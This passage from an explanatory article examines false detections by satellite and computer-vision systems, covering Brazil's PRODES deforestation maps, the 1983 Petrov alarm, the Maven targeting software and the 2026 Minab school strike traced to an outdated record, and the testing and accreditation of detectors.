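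The original rule applied only to clearings above 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, and above 2 or 5 hectares elsewhere, which should screen out many small mistakes along forest edges. The ministry says an overlap between a farm and a mapped clearing is not by itself evidence of an offence, and that farmers can contest the map with the space agency that makes it.

The farmers' confederation CNA warned in *Acesso ao Crédito Rural por restrição PRODES* (2026) that "false positives" could deny credit to people who obey the law. Critics use this term for two different problems. DATAGRO quotes a critic who complained to members of parliament that PRODES reports ordinary work such as clearing pasture or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. If the map records such land as lost native vegetation, that is a false detection, but if a farmer had a permit to cut down real forest, the detection is correct and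 only the conclusion that the farmer broke the law is wrong. Specialists have traditionally drawn much of the PRODES map by eye, so the complaints are weak evidence of how often automated detectors are wrong.

A farmer can appeal against a refused loan, but a successful appeal after the planting season comes too late for that year's harvest. Time matters even more after an earthquake. Even if a rescue team leaves a building that software wrongly marked as collapsed within an hour, someone trapped under a real collapse may die in that time. For a fishing patrol, the loss is usually just fuel and any offenders the boat could have caught elsewhere.

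### Military warning and targeting

The best-known false detection from space came in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed none. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which could not have caused the same error on radar.

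Distrusting a system when it is right can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues describe how the USS Vincennes crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Software has reduced the number of people who might notice an error. Maven, the US military's targeting software, combines computer vision with many other sources. According to Kahn and colleagues, it let 20 people match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

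On 28 February 2026, two US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The known cause was an outdated record, not a false detection. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the site entered Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

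In this case the error was in the ground record, while the images were correct. According to Just Security, officers prepared the strike from the old data without checking it against current imagery. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target, but their checks give little protection if everyone starts from the same database entry. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

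Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but people who described the later internal investigation listed overreliance on AI among several causes. Neither group said that a vision model had detected a military object that wasn't there. But a false detection that entered such a database could pass through the same stages. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that war.

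### What official bodies ask for

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has the most specific programme for overhead images. In August 2024, its director announced a pilot to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). NGA (2024) says accreditation evaluates how sound and robust a programme's methods for developing and testing a model are. By 2026, the agency was inviting companies to submit models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. NGA also lists training in responsible AI among its programmes.

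Accreditation of this kind should catch careless testing. Users can't rely on it to predict precision in a particular desert next month, because precision depends on how rare the target is there and whether anyone has planted decoys.

International texts focus on the people who use the software. Kahn and colleagues quote two of them. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel so that they understand a system's limits and are less likely to trust it too much. A May 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons asks states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Neither passage sets a maximum error rate or specifies how independent a human check must be.

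Such training is worthwhile, since the Israeli analysts adjusted to the precision figure they were given. But the figure has to be right for the search at hand, and establishing it takes many empty tiles. A tester needs about 3,000 representative empty tiles with no false detections to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a detector reports false objects in fewer than 0.1 percent of empty tiles. Showing a rate below 0.001 percent, which would cut the 1,000 false reports in the example to 10, takes about 300,000. If none of those tiles contains a decoy or a patch, the result applies only to ordinary errors.
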